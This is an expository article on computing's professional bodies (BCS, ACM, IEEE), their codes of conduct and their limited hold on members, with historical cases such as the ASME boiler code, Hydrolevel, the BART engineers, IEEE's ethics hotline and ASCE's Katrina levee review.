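# Professional institutes for computing and AI safety: members' duties and public reassurance

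## What computing's professional bodies are and what hold they have on members

A professional body, also called an institute or society, is a membership organisation that sets standards of conduct or competence for people in one occupation. Three of computing's many professional bodies come up in most arguments about the duties of people who build computer systems. They are BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, in the United Kingdom; the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), headquartered in New York; and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), also American, whose members work across electrical engineering as well as computing. All three publish a code of conduct, the written rules that members agree to follow, and make public statements about technology.

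AI has made the role of computing's professional bodies more important. AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, through anything from faults in everyday systems to loss of human control, and these bodies are the nearest thing computing has to the institutions that discipline doctors and lawyers. A body can respond to danger by giving members a safety duty, which is an obligation to prevent, report or refuse to take part in harm to the public, even against their own or their employer's interests. It can also offer public reassurance, which is a statement or credential meant to raise public confidence, and it can do either without the other.

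### The three bodies

BCS dates from 1957. Since 1984 it has held a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown that sets out a body's purposes, according to its *Annual Report 2024/2025* to an international federation of computing societies. On 31 August 2025 it had 69,691 members, including 48,016 full Members, 3,870 Fellows and 13,447 students, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. Members elect a Council, which chooses the charity's honorary officers and advises the Trustee Board that runs it. Few members take part in votes, and BCS's *2026 AGM results* (2026) show 3,083 votes on the appointment of the auditors, roughly one for every 23 members.

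A full Member of BCS pays £187 a year and a student pays £20. Subscriptions brought in only £6.9 million of BCS's £21.9 million income in 2024/25, while qualifications and examinations brought in £12.2 million, much of it from assessing apprentices. That business depends on government policy, and when it shrank, BCS ran a £2.2 million deficit and cut about 40 jobs.

ACM, founded in 1947, is larger and more academic. Tom Crick, its Secretary/Treasurer since July 2026, reports in a post on his election that it has 103,009 members, more than half of them outside the United States, and sponsors 250 conferences a year. A Council of 16 governs the society, and members directly elect its president, vice president and secretary/treasurer for two-year terms (Crick, 2026, *New role*). A paid chief executive runs the staff. ACM's revenue was $88.3 million in 2024, according to tax filings reproduced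 by Civic Intelligence.

The ACM gets most of its money from what it sells to researchers and their universities. *A high-level summary and interpretation of ACM finances* (Bowman, 2023), written by an ACM member, lists $24.5 million from publishing out of a total of $66 million in an earlier year. ACM's leaders replied to his criticism of its reserves in *The ACM's Reserves Enable Its Mission*, published in Communications of the ACM. They wrote that the annual surplus comes from conferences, investments and advertising, and that membership dues contribute nothing to it.

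According to the entry *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)* in UIA's directory of international associations, IEEE took its present form on 1 January 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (1884) merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers (1912). IEEE now has over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, including engineers, scientists and allied professionals, and 69 percent live outside the United States. Its computing arm, the IEEE Computer Society, advertises more than 370,000 "community members" in *Join the Largest Global Community in Computing*, but that figure may include people who do not pay dues.

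IEEE has far larger finances, with revenue of $714 million in 2024. Impala's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Inc*, a summary of IEEE's tax filings, attributes 88 percent of that to "program services", the tax form's heading for income from a charity's own activities. Volunteers sit on the board, and each president serves one year as president-elect, one in office and one as past president.

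Only parts of each organisation speak to governments and the press. ACM has technology policy committees for the United States and for Europe. IEEE-USA handles the careers and public policy interests of IEEE's American members, and its president sits on the IEEE board, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Electrical And Electronics Engineers Inc*. At BCS, an Influence Board oversees policy work, and a Fellows Technical Advisory Group (F-TAG) of senior members reviews documents before publication. A statement of what "BCS believes" or "ACM urges" is therefore usually a text that a committee of volunteers and staff has agreed.

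These committees speak for a small share of the occupation. BCS says that "well over a million" people work directly in information technology in the United Kingdom. Its non-student members would make up less than 6 percent of them even if all those members worked in British IT, and the true share is lower because some live abroad and some have retired. The worldwide share is harder to estimate, but industry estimates of the number of software developers start at more than 20 million. The three bodies together have about 706,000 members, which would be less than 4 percent of that number even if every member wrote software and nobody belonged to two of the bodies. Their headline membership figures do not separate out people who build AI models, so they cannot be used to work out what share of those people are members.

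### Learned societies, chartered institutes and licensing authorities

A learned society exists to advance a subject. It publishes journals, runs conferences and gives prizes, and a member who leaves loses discounts and contact with other members. ACM and IEEE are mainly learned societies, though IEEE also writes technical standards that manufacturers use.

A chartered institute does some of the same work, but its Royal Charter also lets it assess a person's competence and conduct and award a title. BCS awards the title Chartered IT Professional (CITP) and keeps a public register of holders. The charter protects the title but gives BCS no control over who does the work, so anyone in Britain may design a hospital's records system or train an AI model without permission from BCS or any other institute.

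A licensing authority does have that control, because the law gives it. In the United Kingdom, separate organisations handle doctors' education, representation and licensing. The royal colleges examine specialists and promote learning. The British Medical Association is the doctors' trade union and professional association, and expulsion from it does not affect a doctor's right to treat patients. The General Medical Council keeps the statutory register. A doctor struck off it by a tribunal may not practise, so she cannot work as a hospital doctor, prescribe or sign a death certificate. In the United States, state medical boards hold the equivalent power, and membership of the American Medical Association is voluntary.

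None of the three computing bodies has anything like this. BCS says its Registration and Standards Committee exercises "the responsibilities of BCS as the regulator", but only for standards that BCS itself has developed. If BCS expelled a software engineer for hiding a dangerous fault, she would lose the letters after her name and her entry on the register, but she could keep working in the same job unless her employer required registration.

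BCS would like more employers to require registration. *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) asks the government to make it an essential condition of every technology role in the public sector, including contractors' roles, and compares the people in those roles with doctors, lawyers and engineers. BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* extends the demand to everyone in a high-stakes technology job, especially in AI, including at private companies. If employers agreed, expelled members would lose their jobs, and BCS would have some of a licensing authority's power without a statute. As of December 2026, registration for computing work remains voluntary unless an employer asks for it.

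### Four ways to influence a member

The code of conduct is a professional body's most direct hold on its members. Members accept it on joining, and the body may answer a breach with a warning, suspension or expulsion. BCS has told its international federation that its code is "observed by every BCS member", but it can know only that every member has agreed to the code. A BCS working group has been reviewing the text. The penalties deter members only as far as they want to stay, and people often leave computing societies just because of the fee. BCS itself calls retention a challenge.

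Entry requirements and credentials select and train people before anything goes wrong. An assessor can ask a candidate for CITP about ethics as well as databases, and can refuse the title. An institute's hold on its members grows with the value of the credential, so a title that employers ignore gives the institute little influence. The minutes of a BCS (2025) branch meeting record that corporate sign-ups were slow because companies do not always recognise the value of membership. ACM and IEEE set no examination for ordinary membership.

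Professional bodies also make public statements in the profession's name. ACM (2026) describes itself as strengthening "the computing profession's collective voice", and Summit Search Solutions' *Chief Executive Officer*, an advertisement for the society's top job, listed the ability to speak on behalf of over 100,000 members among its attractions. Such statements bind nobody, but they can influence members by showing them what respectable colleagues think, and an engineer can show them to a sceptical manager. They probably influence outsiders more, since ministers and journalists have fewer ways to tell whether a committee speaks for the field.

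The fourth way, and the one a member with a real safety problem would notice most, is how the body responds when she is in conflict with her employer. It can pay for a lawyer, write to the company, give evidence in court or honour her publicly afterwards. It can also discipline her for breaching confidentiality, or do nothing. Money limits what it can do. IEEE had net assets of just over $1 billion at the end of 2023 and could fund a long legal fight if its board chose to. BCS had £5.2 million in August 2025, and its readily usable reserves were below its own minimum target.

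Divided loyalties also limit these bodies. BCS says it serves IT professionals, their employers and society at large. Employers buy its services and have their own advisory group within BCS. In a dispute over an unsafe system, two of these groups are on opposite sides, and BCS's purposes do not settle which one it should support.

### Two accounts of what professions are for

Sociologists have long disagreed about why occupations organise in this way. In the older account, usually associated with Talcott Parsons, professions protect the public. Markets work badly when clients cannot assess the work, as when a patient cannot judge a surgeon's technique or a passenger cannot inspect a bridge. Society therefore lets the experts govern themselves, and in exchange they police one another and put the client's interest above their own, obligations they set out in a code of conduct.

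The rival account starts from what the experts gain. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that professions are projects for turning scarce knowledge into status and income. In her account, they do this by controlling the market for a service. They decide who counts as qualified, then persuade the state and the public to prefer those people, and claims of trustworthiness help them do so. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) added that occupations compete for jurisdiction over kinds of work, pressing their claims in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace.

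Eliot Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970) criticised self-government among doctors, who tended to avoid a bad colleague rather than stop him from practising. But in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), he defended professional control as a better way to organise some work than either free markets or managers.

BCS's campaign for registration fits both accounts. People who run systems that decide benefit claims or handle medical records can do serious harm, and the public has no means of checking their competence. But BCS also assesses candidates, keeps the register, and earns more than half its income from qualifications and examinations, so it would gain customers if a government adopted its proposal. That interest does not refute the argument about harm, since licensing made doctors richer and also protects patients. Motive is a poor test here, and it makes more sense to ask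 three questions about each act of a professional body.

1. Does it oblige members to do anything costly? A rule that tells members to act with integrity costs nothing to accept. A rule that tells them to refuse to sign off a system they believe unsafe may cost them a promotion or a job, and only a rule of that sort is a safety duty.

2. Does it describe the risk accurately? Reassurance is warranted when the evidence supports the confidence it creates, and unwarranted when it does not. Exaggerated alarm fails this test too. The evidence has to concern the danger itself. BCS argues that a register would "reassure the public" that qualified and accountable people protect their data and wellbeing, and it rests the case on a survey in which people said they would trust registered professionals more. That is good evidence that registration would reassure. Whether registered professionals build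 safer systems is a separate matter, and a survey of public trust cannot settle it.

3. Can it be enforced? Someone has to see the breach, be willing to complain, and complain to a body that can impose a penalty the member would mind. In a 1983 study of American professional codes, Abbott found that enforcement depended heavily on how visible the offence was. That is awkward for software and worse for AI. Much of the work goes on inside private companies under confidentiality agreements, where the only people who could report a breach are colleagues with their own jobs to lose.

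## How engineering societies dealt with public danger, 1900s to 2008

American engineers had national societies for about sixty years before those societies wrote codes of conduct. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) dates from 1852 and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) from 1880. In 1906 the electrical engineers' institute, the AIEE (later merged into IEEE), voted to turn a speech by its president, Schuyler Wheeler, into a code. Its board adopted the code in March 1912. ASME and ASCE had codes by 1914, and every other major American engineering society had one by 1915.

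### From the employer's interests to public safety

The AIEE code of 1912 made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". An engineer who found a dangerous defect was expected to try to remedy it and tell the client or employer, but the code gave no guidance on what to do if they ignored him. ASCE's first code had six canons, all about dealings with clients and other engineers, and did not mention a duty to the public, as ASCE (2007) has acknowledged.

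In 1946 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) approved common canons drawn up by a joint committee of the engineering societies, and it printed them in January 1947, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. Under the canons, an engineer was to have "due regard" for the safety of the public and of employees affected by his work. This was a weak standard, because an engineer could weigh the danger against the employer's deadline, choose to meet the deadline, and still comply.

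A code that calls the duty to the public "paramount" ranks it first whenever it conflicts with another duty. By 1973 an NSPE member had to treat "his duty to the public welfare as paramount" and to notify the proper authority of conditions that endangered the public. ASCE's board adopted the now standard form in 1976, that engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". IEEE's 1974 code told members to protect the public's safety and speak out against abuses but did not rank that duty first, though its present code does use "paramount". Many versions also limit the duty. In the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of ASABE, the society of American agricultural engineers, it applies to engineers "in the performance of their professional duties", so it is unclear whether it covers a danger that a member notices in someone else's work.

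The societies rewrote their codes partly out of concern for the public, but ASCE (2011) also describes two pressures in the 1970s. Scandals had shaken public confidence in engineers, and governments were attacking the codes as restraints on trade. In early 1975 the Department of Justice told ASCE that it intended to sue over three of its canons, and Arizona's attorney general objected to four provisions later that year. ASCE dropped two of its original canons to comply with a decree against bans on price competition. NSPE defended its own ban on competitive bidding up to the Supreme Court, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, and lost in 1978. NSPE, one of the main engineering societies, was therefore using public safety to defend its members' fees while engineers were promising to put public safety first.

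### Layton's argument about business control

The best-known explanation of why the early codes favoured employers comes from the historian Edwin Layton, who argued in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) that business interests dominated the American societies. Engineers usually advanced by becoming managers, and the societies treated responsibility for large projects as a sign of professional standing, so company executives rose to the top of the societies too. The societies also needed the companies' goodwill and money. Reformers such as Morris Cooke of ASME tried in the 1910s to make the societies serve the public independently of business, but had mostly failed by the 1920s.

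The committee that wrote the AIEE code fits this account. A 1912 newspaper report, *Electrical Engineers' Code of Principles*, lists its six members. Three came from companies. Wheeler was president of Crocker-Wheeler, Charles Steinmetz worked for General Electric, and the third ran motive power for New York's Interborough Rapid Transit. The others were two consulting engineers, who depended on clients, and an army officer. Some IEEE members think little has changed. Elden, in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, claims that business members have led the electrical societies since 1912 at the expense of members' professionalism.

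Peter Meiksins argued in *The "Revolt of the Engineers" Reconsidered* (1988) that Layton had treated different groups of rebels as one. According to Meiksins, Cooke and other prominent reformers wanted engineers to have public influence, while ordinary salaried engineers mostly wanted better pay and conditions. He thought this division weakened the revolt, as did resistance from business. There is also evidence that industry did not always control IEEE's leadership. In GRID (1976), the newsletter of IEEE's San Francisco Bay Area Council, a local section complained that too many of the institute's appointed officers were educators rather than engineers in industry.

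The philosopher Michael Davis treats a code as an agreement among engineers that protects each of them from pressure. An engineer who alone refuses to cut a corner may lose her job to a colleague who will, but if most engineers refuse, the employer gains less by replacing her. On this view, even a society full of company employees has reason to adopt a demanding code. The argument depends on engineers expecting their colleagues to follow the code, and the history of the societies gives them mixed grounds for expecting that.

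### The boiler code

ASME's greatest contribution to public safety came from a committee in which business was heavily represented. By ASME's account, boilers exploded thousands of times in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. The state then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME set up its own committee in 1911.

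Edward Meier, the ASME president who proposed the society's boiler code, also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The code committee's chairman, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the other members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. The committee published the first edition in 1915, with 114 small pages of rules for building boilers and for the pressures they could safely hold.

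Manufacturers had good reasons to want uniform boiler rules. Each state with a boiler law had its own inspections, and one campaigner for uniform laws described seeing a boiler with 22 official stamps. A single standard made it cheaper to sell across state lines, and probably made it harder for careless firms to undercut careful ones.

The ASME boiler code was advisory until governments adopted it. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which one of its founders called "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code, and later 49 had written parts of it into law. Enforcement therefore did not depend on a colleague's willingness to complain, because an inspector with legal authority examined the boiler whether or not its maker belonged to ASME. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, British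 law moved the same way for some building work.

The code made the safe design a legal requirement, so an engineer who insisted on it was only asking the employer to obey the law. Unusually, it placed no personal duty on engineers to speak out or refuse work.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in boilers the code caused. ASME calls the safety record "outstanding", but ASME wrote the code, and better steel, welding and controls arrived over the same decades. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of nineteenth-century steamboats, found that an 1852 federal law sharply reduced explosions, but that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. Federal research on boilers may have helped more than federal rules. A code also protects people only where officials apply it. In 2017 a pressure vessel exploded at the Loy-Lange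 Box Company in St. Louis and killed four people. The city did not require annual inspections to follow the National Board's inspection code until a new ordinance in November 2025, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*.

### Hydrolevel

The boiler code was useful because it had authority, which also gave people a reason to abuse it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how two volunteers did this.

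A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay, which kept surges and bubbles from shutting the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, from McDonnell & Miller.

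John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Together they planned an inquiry asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the inquiry to Hardin as subcommittee chairman, and he wrote the reply.

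ASME's procedures let the subcommittee's chairman answer without consulting the other members as long as he called the answer "unofficial". A staff member signed it without checking it, and ASME sent it out on its letterhead on 29 April 1971. The letter warned that with a time delay on the fuel cutoff there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That was misleading, because a cutoff placed high enough on the boiler would stop the fuel in time even with the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

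ASME had two chances to put this right. When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, the committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning paragraph that James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, had suggested. In 1974, after an article in the Wall Street Journal, ASME's Professional Practice Committee investigated, concluded that every official had acted properly and commended James for being forthright. It did not discover that he had helped draft the inquiry, which emerged only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit, receiving only salvage value.

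McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle because it believed it should not be held responsible for volunteers' unauthorised conduct, according to ASCE's general counsel (Hoke, 2011, *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*). The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three.

Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion rested on "apparent authority", the rule that an organisation is liable for what its agents do when outsiders reasonably take them to be acting for it. Customers believed the letter because it came from ASME. Blackmun also argued that if ASME were liable only for acts it had approved, it would do best to know as little as possible about what its committees were doing, whereas liability for unapproved acts as well would give it reason to check.

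Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought this was unfair to a nonprofit organisation that had gained nothing from the fraud. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell warned that it might stop answering them. IEEE had filed a brief on ASME's side. Blackmun's practical argument was stronger, since ASME had already begun publishing its written interpretations so that competitors and other engineers could spot a bad one. According to Hoke, ASME ended up with a $4.5 million judgment against it.

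The letter shows that a false warning can harm the public too, since customers frightened by a rival lost access to a legitimate product. It also shows that a society's rules may achieve little when nobody with the evidence wants to share it. Hoke thinks James and Hardin would have breached three canons of ASCE's code. But in a 1973 memo recommending that James's employer keep him, an executive there praised his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies". This case is much closer to Layton's picture than the original boiler code is, because here one company's interests diverged from the public's.

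### Three engineers at BART

In the Hydrolevel case, members abused their society's name, whereas in the case of San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), members asked societies for help. Most of this account comes from Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who campaigned for the BART members within IEEE. *Divided Loyalties* (1980), by Robert Anderson, Robert Perrucci and colleagues, gives more of the management's view.

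Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, worried from the late 1960s about the automatic train control system that Westinghouse was building. According to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Hjortsvang wrote his superiors five memos. In one, he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, found his managers just as unresponsive to his concerns about poor installation and testing.

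In late 1971 the three engineers took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, who made the dispute public. The board voted by a large majority to back its managers. Management then identified the engineers and, in early March 1972, dismissed them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang told Friedlander, in *Three Engineers vs. BART*, that BART's general manager had accused them of disloyalty. On 2 October, three weeks after the first passengers rode the system, a faulty transistor made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train overran the Fremont station, injuring several people. Later investigations by the state legislature and a panel of senior engineers broadly confirmed the three men's criticisms.

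Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had phoned its president, William Jones, before the board's vote. The society soon investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest and sent the state Senate a report that led to the legislature's own inquiry. But it never went to court for them. In November 1972 several of its officers, including Jones, accused the local chapter that had investigated the case of unethical conduct, citing a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. Unger writes in *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that the society had nevertheless dropped out of the case by the end of the year, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the contractors.

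IEEE became involved later, when its Committee on Social Implications of Technology published an account of the case in September 1973. In March 1974 the committee asked the board of directors to intervene and to set up permanent support for members in similar trouble. On 9 January 1975 IEEE filed an amicus brief, a submission to a court from someone who is not a party, in the engineers' lawsuit. IEEE took no side on the facts, but argued that every engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

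The court never ruled on this. Soon after IEEE filed its brief, BART offered to settle, and the engineers, who had sued for $885,000, accepted a reported $75,000. They were short of money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The timing suggests the brief helped, but nobody can be sure how much. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted, in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, that a professional code may sometimes support a claim for wrongful dismissal, though the doctor who brought that case lost.

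In 1978 IEEE's committee gave the three engineers its first award for service in the public interest, a certificate and $750 each. Speaking out had harmed all three engineers' careers, which took a year or two to recover. IEEE lost little by comparison when it filed its brief. But the brief publicly committed a large society to a legal rule that would have constrained its members' employers, and the California society did not go that far in the end.

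### IEEE's ethics hotline

The other half of the committee's request took longer. In 1978 IEEE set up a Member Conduct Committee to discipline members who broke the code and to recommend support for members whose employers had punished them for following it. Its first case was that of Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after warning that a computer project could slow down New York City's police dispatching. IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* notes that the committee did not publicise its support for her, so the social implications group did. After that, by Unger's account, the support function went almost unused for 18 years, probably because hardly any members knew it existed. IEEE used the disciplinary function once in the same period.

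IEEE made a second attempt in the 1990s. Its board created an Ethics Committee in 1995, and in August 1996 the committee opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work. Volunteers answered one or two inquiries a week, mostly by email. They gave no legal advice and did not speak for IEEE. One inquiry came from an engineer who had found that a misplaced valve on his company's respirator could expose infants to dangerously high lung pressure. A hospital programmer reported that a team working on an intensive care monitor planned to cut back on testing because it was behind schedule. The hotline referred two callers to the Member Conduct Committee, which recommended support for both, and IEEE's Executive Committee approved it. IEEE had not supported anyone in this way since Edgerton.

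The Executive Committee closed the hotline in August 1997, a year after it opened. IEEE's reasons are known mainly through Unger, who chaired the Ethics Committee and answered many of the inquiries. IEEE's lawyers and its Insurance Committee thought someone might sue over the advice. Unger replied that nobody had, and that the American accountants' institute, with about as many members as IEEE, took over 7,000 ethics calls a year without a lawsuit. A task force appointed by the Executive Committee got quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance cover and recommended reopening the hotline immediately. The Executive Committee refused in February 1998, after excluding Unger and hearing from its lawyer in a closed session.

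The lawyers also objected to Unger's plan for a fund of voluntary contributions to help engineers in such disputes. They thought it might endanger IEEE's tax-exempt status. When the Ethics Committee agreed to ask the tax authorities for a ruling, it heard that asking might draw their attention to IEEE's other activities.

The worry about lawsuits had some basis. The Hydrolevel case, which Unger himself cites, had shown that a society could have to pay millions for what one volunteer wrote in its name. But that case concerned standards, and according to Unger, insurers considered IEEE's standards work so risky that IEEE carried the risk itself. IEEE accepted a large uninsured liability for work that industry valued, but closed a service for individual engineers that it could have insured cheaply. A different legal department might have made the same choice without any hostility to ethics,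 but an engineer with a dangerous respirator to report would still have lost the service.

The social implications group continued to honour dissenters. In 2001 it gave its award to Salvador Castro, whose case concerned the infant respirator, as IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support* records. But in December 2015 a critic complained, in *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, that IEEE still barred its ethics and conduct committee from supporting members whose disputes with their employers threatened their jobs.

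### The New Orleans levees

When Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, levees and floodwalls failed across New Orleans. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the system, set up a task force to study the failures and asked the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) to review the task force's work. ASCE created an External Review Panel of outside experts and received a $1.1 million grant from the Corps.

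In March 2006 the panel pressed the Corps to check the levees that were still standing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Want Levees in New Orleans to Be Checked* reported. Its final report, in June 2007, blamed poor design and incorrect engineering data used by the Corps. Most of the trouble came from the press release ASCE issued with that report, preserved as Newswise's *Hurricane Katrina Move Beyond Sound Bites and Armchair Theories*. The release listed public "perceptions" followed by "realities". One of the perceptions was that New Orleans would have escaped devastation if the levees had held. ASCE replied that even without any breaches about 686 people would have died, compared with 1,118 confirmed deaths, and property damage would have been $17 billion instead of $21 billion.

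ASCE presented those figures as estimates for a city whose levees and floodwalls had both held, but they came from a scenario in which only the floodwalls held and the levees breached as they had in the real storm. ASCE was therefore telling the public that the flood would have been a catastrophe even if the levees and floodwalls had held, based on a calculation that included many of the engineering failures. The same press release quoted the panel's chairman blaming "questionable engineering and management decisions", but a reader who remembered the numbers would have thought those decisions mattered less than they did.

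Raymond Seed, a civil engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had led an independent study of the levees. In October 2007 he sent ASCE's president a 42-page letter accusing ASCE and the Corps of working together to promote misleading findings and obstruct independent investigators. *NOLA levee investigator charges engineer group, Army Corps with unethical behavior* (Sturgis, 2007) reports that Seed described a four-hour argument in which an ASCE official and a Corps scientist tried to stop his team from speaking at a news conference. He also called the Corps' funding a conflict of interest. A Corps general disputed the allegations, pointing out that the Corps' own staff lived in New Orleans behind the levees they had built.

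Some critics distinguished the panel's work from ASCE's publicity. In *Letter to David G. Mongan*, Bea, Prochaska, van Heerden and colleagues asked ASCE's president to retract the press release but called the report itself "a fair analysis". Tom Jackson, a former ASCE president who had sat on the panel, also called the publicity misleading and said he did not know whether that was deliberate.

ASCE asked Sherwood Boehlert, a retired congressman, to lead an outside task force on how it conducts such investigations, and sent the specific allegations to its standing Committee on Professional Conduct. ASCE's president told members that comment before the conduct committee finished would be ["premature and inappropriate"](S18) and promised to publish its findings.

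*Task force wants ethics policy for engineers* (Burdeau, 2008) reported that Boehlert's group called for a policy on conflicts of interest in September 2008. According to the campaigners' summary in *Integrity of Corps of Engineers levee study questioned*, the group also recommended that a separate source fund any review costing over $1 million, and that ASCE's headquarters help assessment teams without controlling them. In July 2009, ASCE approved a manual for disaster assessments, with sections on funding, conflicts of interest and public communication.

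The conduct committee reported in April 2009, after 13 months. It dismissed every charge of misconduct, according to *ASCE Ethics Committee Clears Staff and Members* in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record. But it found that the press release had misused the scenario and falsely claimed that Katrina's surge in Mississippi had been higher than the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. It concluded that ASCE had "inadvertently conveyed a misleading impression" of the role of engineering failures, and that a clarification two weeks later had not fully corrected that impression.

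Seed's charge of collusion therefore remains unproved, but he was partly right that ASCE had softened the story for the public. The committee had limited independence because all its members had to be past directors of the society. ASCE's president said its findings should "reaffirm confidence" in the research on the levees. That was an odd use of an inquiry into whether ASCE had misled people, and it shows how a disciplinary process can itself be used to reassure the public.

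### What made the difference

No society in these cases protected the public by disciplining a member who had endangered it. The only formal ethics charge in the BART affair was against the engineers who investigated. The "paramount" clauses gave an engineer, and IEEE's lawyers, something to cite against an employer, but they did little unless somebody was willing to use them.

Outside power mattered more than the societies' own efforts. State inspectors turned ASME's boiler code from advice into a requirement, and the Senate and the courts uncovered what had happened in the Hydrolevel case after ASME's own investigators had failed to. IEEE's hotline had no outside backing, and a few officers could close it in one meeting.

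Money mattered too, though less simply than Layton suggests. Manufacturers sat on the boiler code committee, and the code succeeded because a common standard was good for their trade. Societies did worse when safety threatened their members' employers, a paying client or their own finances, as it did for the California engineers, ASCE and IEEE. It may therefore be most useful to know who would lose if a society's safety work succeeded.

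The last difference was in how carefully the societies checked their documents. The boiler code and the levee panel's report were long technical documents that several experts had argued over. The Hydrolevel letter and the Katrina press release were short, went out in a society's name with too little checking, and misled people. They were also the documents customers and journalists were most likely to read.

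## Computing societies and the risks of computers, 1966 to 1992

ACM wrote rules of conduct much earlier in its life than the engineering societies had. Its Council adopted guidelines for "professional conduct in information processing" on 11 November 1966, when ACM was nineteen years old. ACM replaced them with a fuller code in 1972 and another in 1992, and it keeps the old texts in an online archive.

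### Guidelines in 1966, penalties in 1972

In its 1966 guidelines, ACM asked members to have "proper regard" for the public's health, privacy, safety and general welfare, a standard as weak as the "due regard" in the engineers' canons of 1947. It also asked them to oppose exaggerated claims about computers. ACM set no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

The 1972 code had three layers: canons stating general principles, "ethical considerations" describing ideals, and disciplinary rules binding every member. Members who broke the rules risked admonition, suspension or expulsion. According to the opening of the preamble, members would benefit from public recognition of computing as a profession, which depended partly on their keeping to a code.

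ACM dealt with public harm mostly in the parts of its code that it could not enforce, which said members "should consider" the public's health, privacy and welfare. The binding rule required only that a member give employers or clients a professional opinion about any bad consequences for the public of work they proposed to him. If they went ahead anyway, he could build the system and stay in good standing. The electrical engineers had adopted a roughly similar rule in 1912, and by 1973 NSPE expected its members to notify the proper authority as well.

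### The resolution of 1984

By the early 1980s banks, hospitals and governments depended on computers. In *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (2025), the historian Devin Kennedy points to two 1981 studies in which the US Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD warned of "societal vulnerability" to computer failures.

The ACM Council responded on 8 October 1984 with a resolution declaring that computer systems can and do fail, and that nobody should take their reliability for granted, least of all where failure would put the public at extreme risk. Its examples included air traffic control, weapons and medical systems. The Council also thought that developers could reduce the risks to reasonable levels, and that the public had a right to insist on this before anyone installed a system.

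Kennedy sees ACM's 1984 resolution as an attempt to shore up confidence in computers. Since the Vietnam War, some members had wanted ACM to speak out against military uses of computing, and the resolution rejected those calls in favour of a narrower idea of responsibility. Kennedy is probably right about the motive, but a body that only wanted to reassure people is unlikely to have started by telling them that its members' products fail. The resolution also made confidence in computers depend on developers doing better work. It described the risk accurately but gave members no new duties.

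### The RISKS Forum

The resolution's main practical result was a mailing list. Adele Goldberg, ACM's president, described the Council's debate to members in February 1985, and ACM placed the new mailing list under its Committee on Computers and Public Policy. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International in California, became the committee's chairman and the list's moderator.

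Neumann had been collecting failures for years. He founded an ACM newsletter, Software Engineering Notes, in 1976, and in June 1983 he went through its back issues to compile a list, *Computer Disasters* (1983), for a conference panel on human safety.

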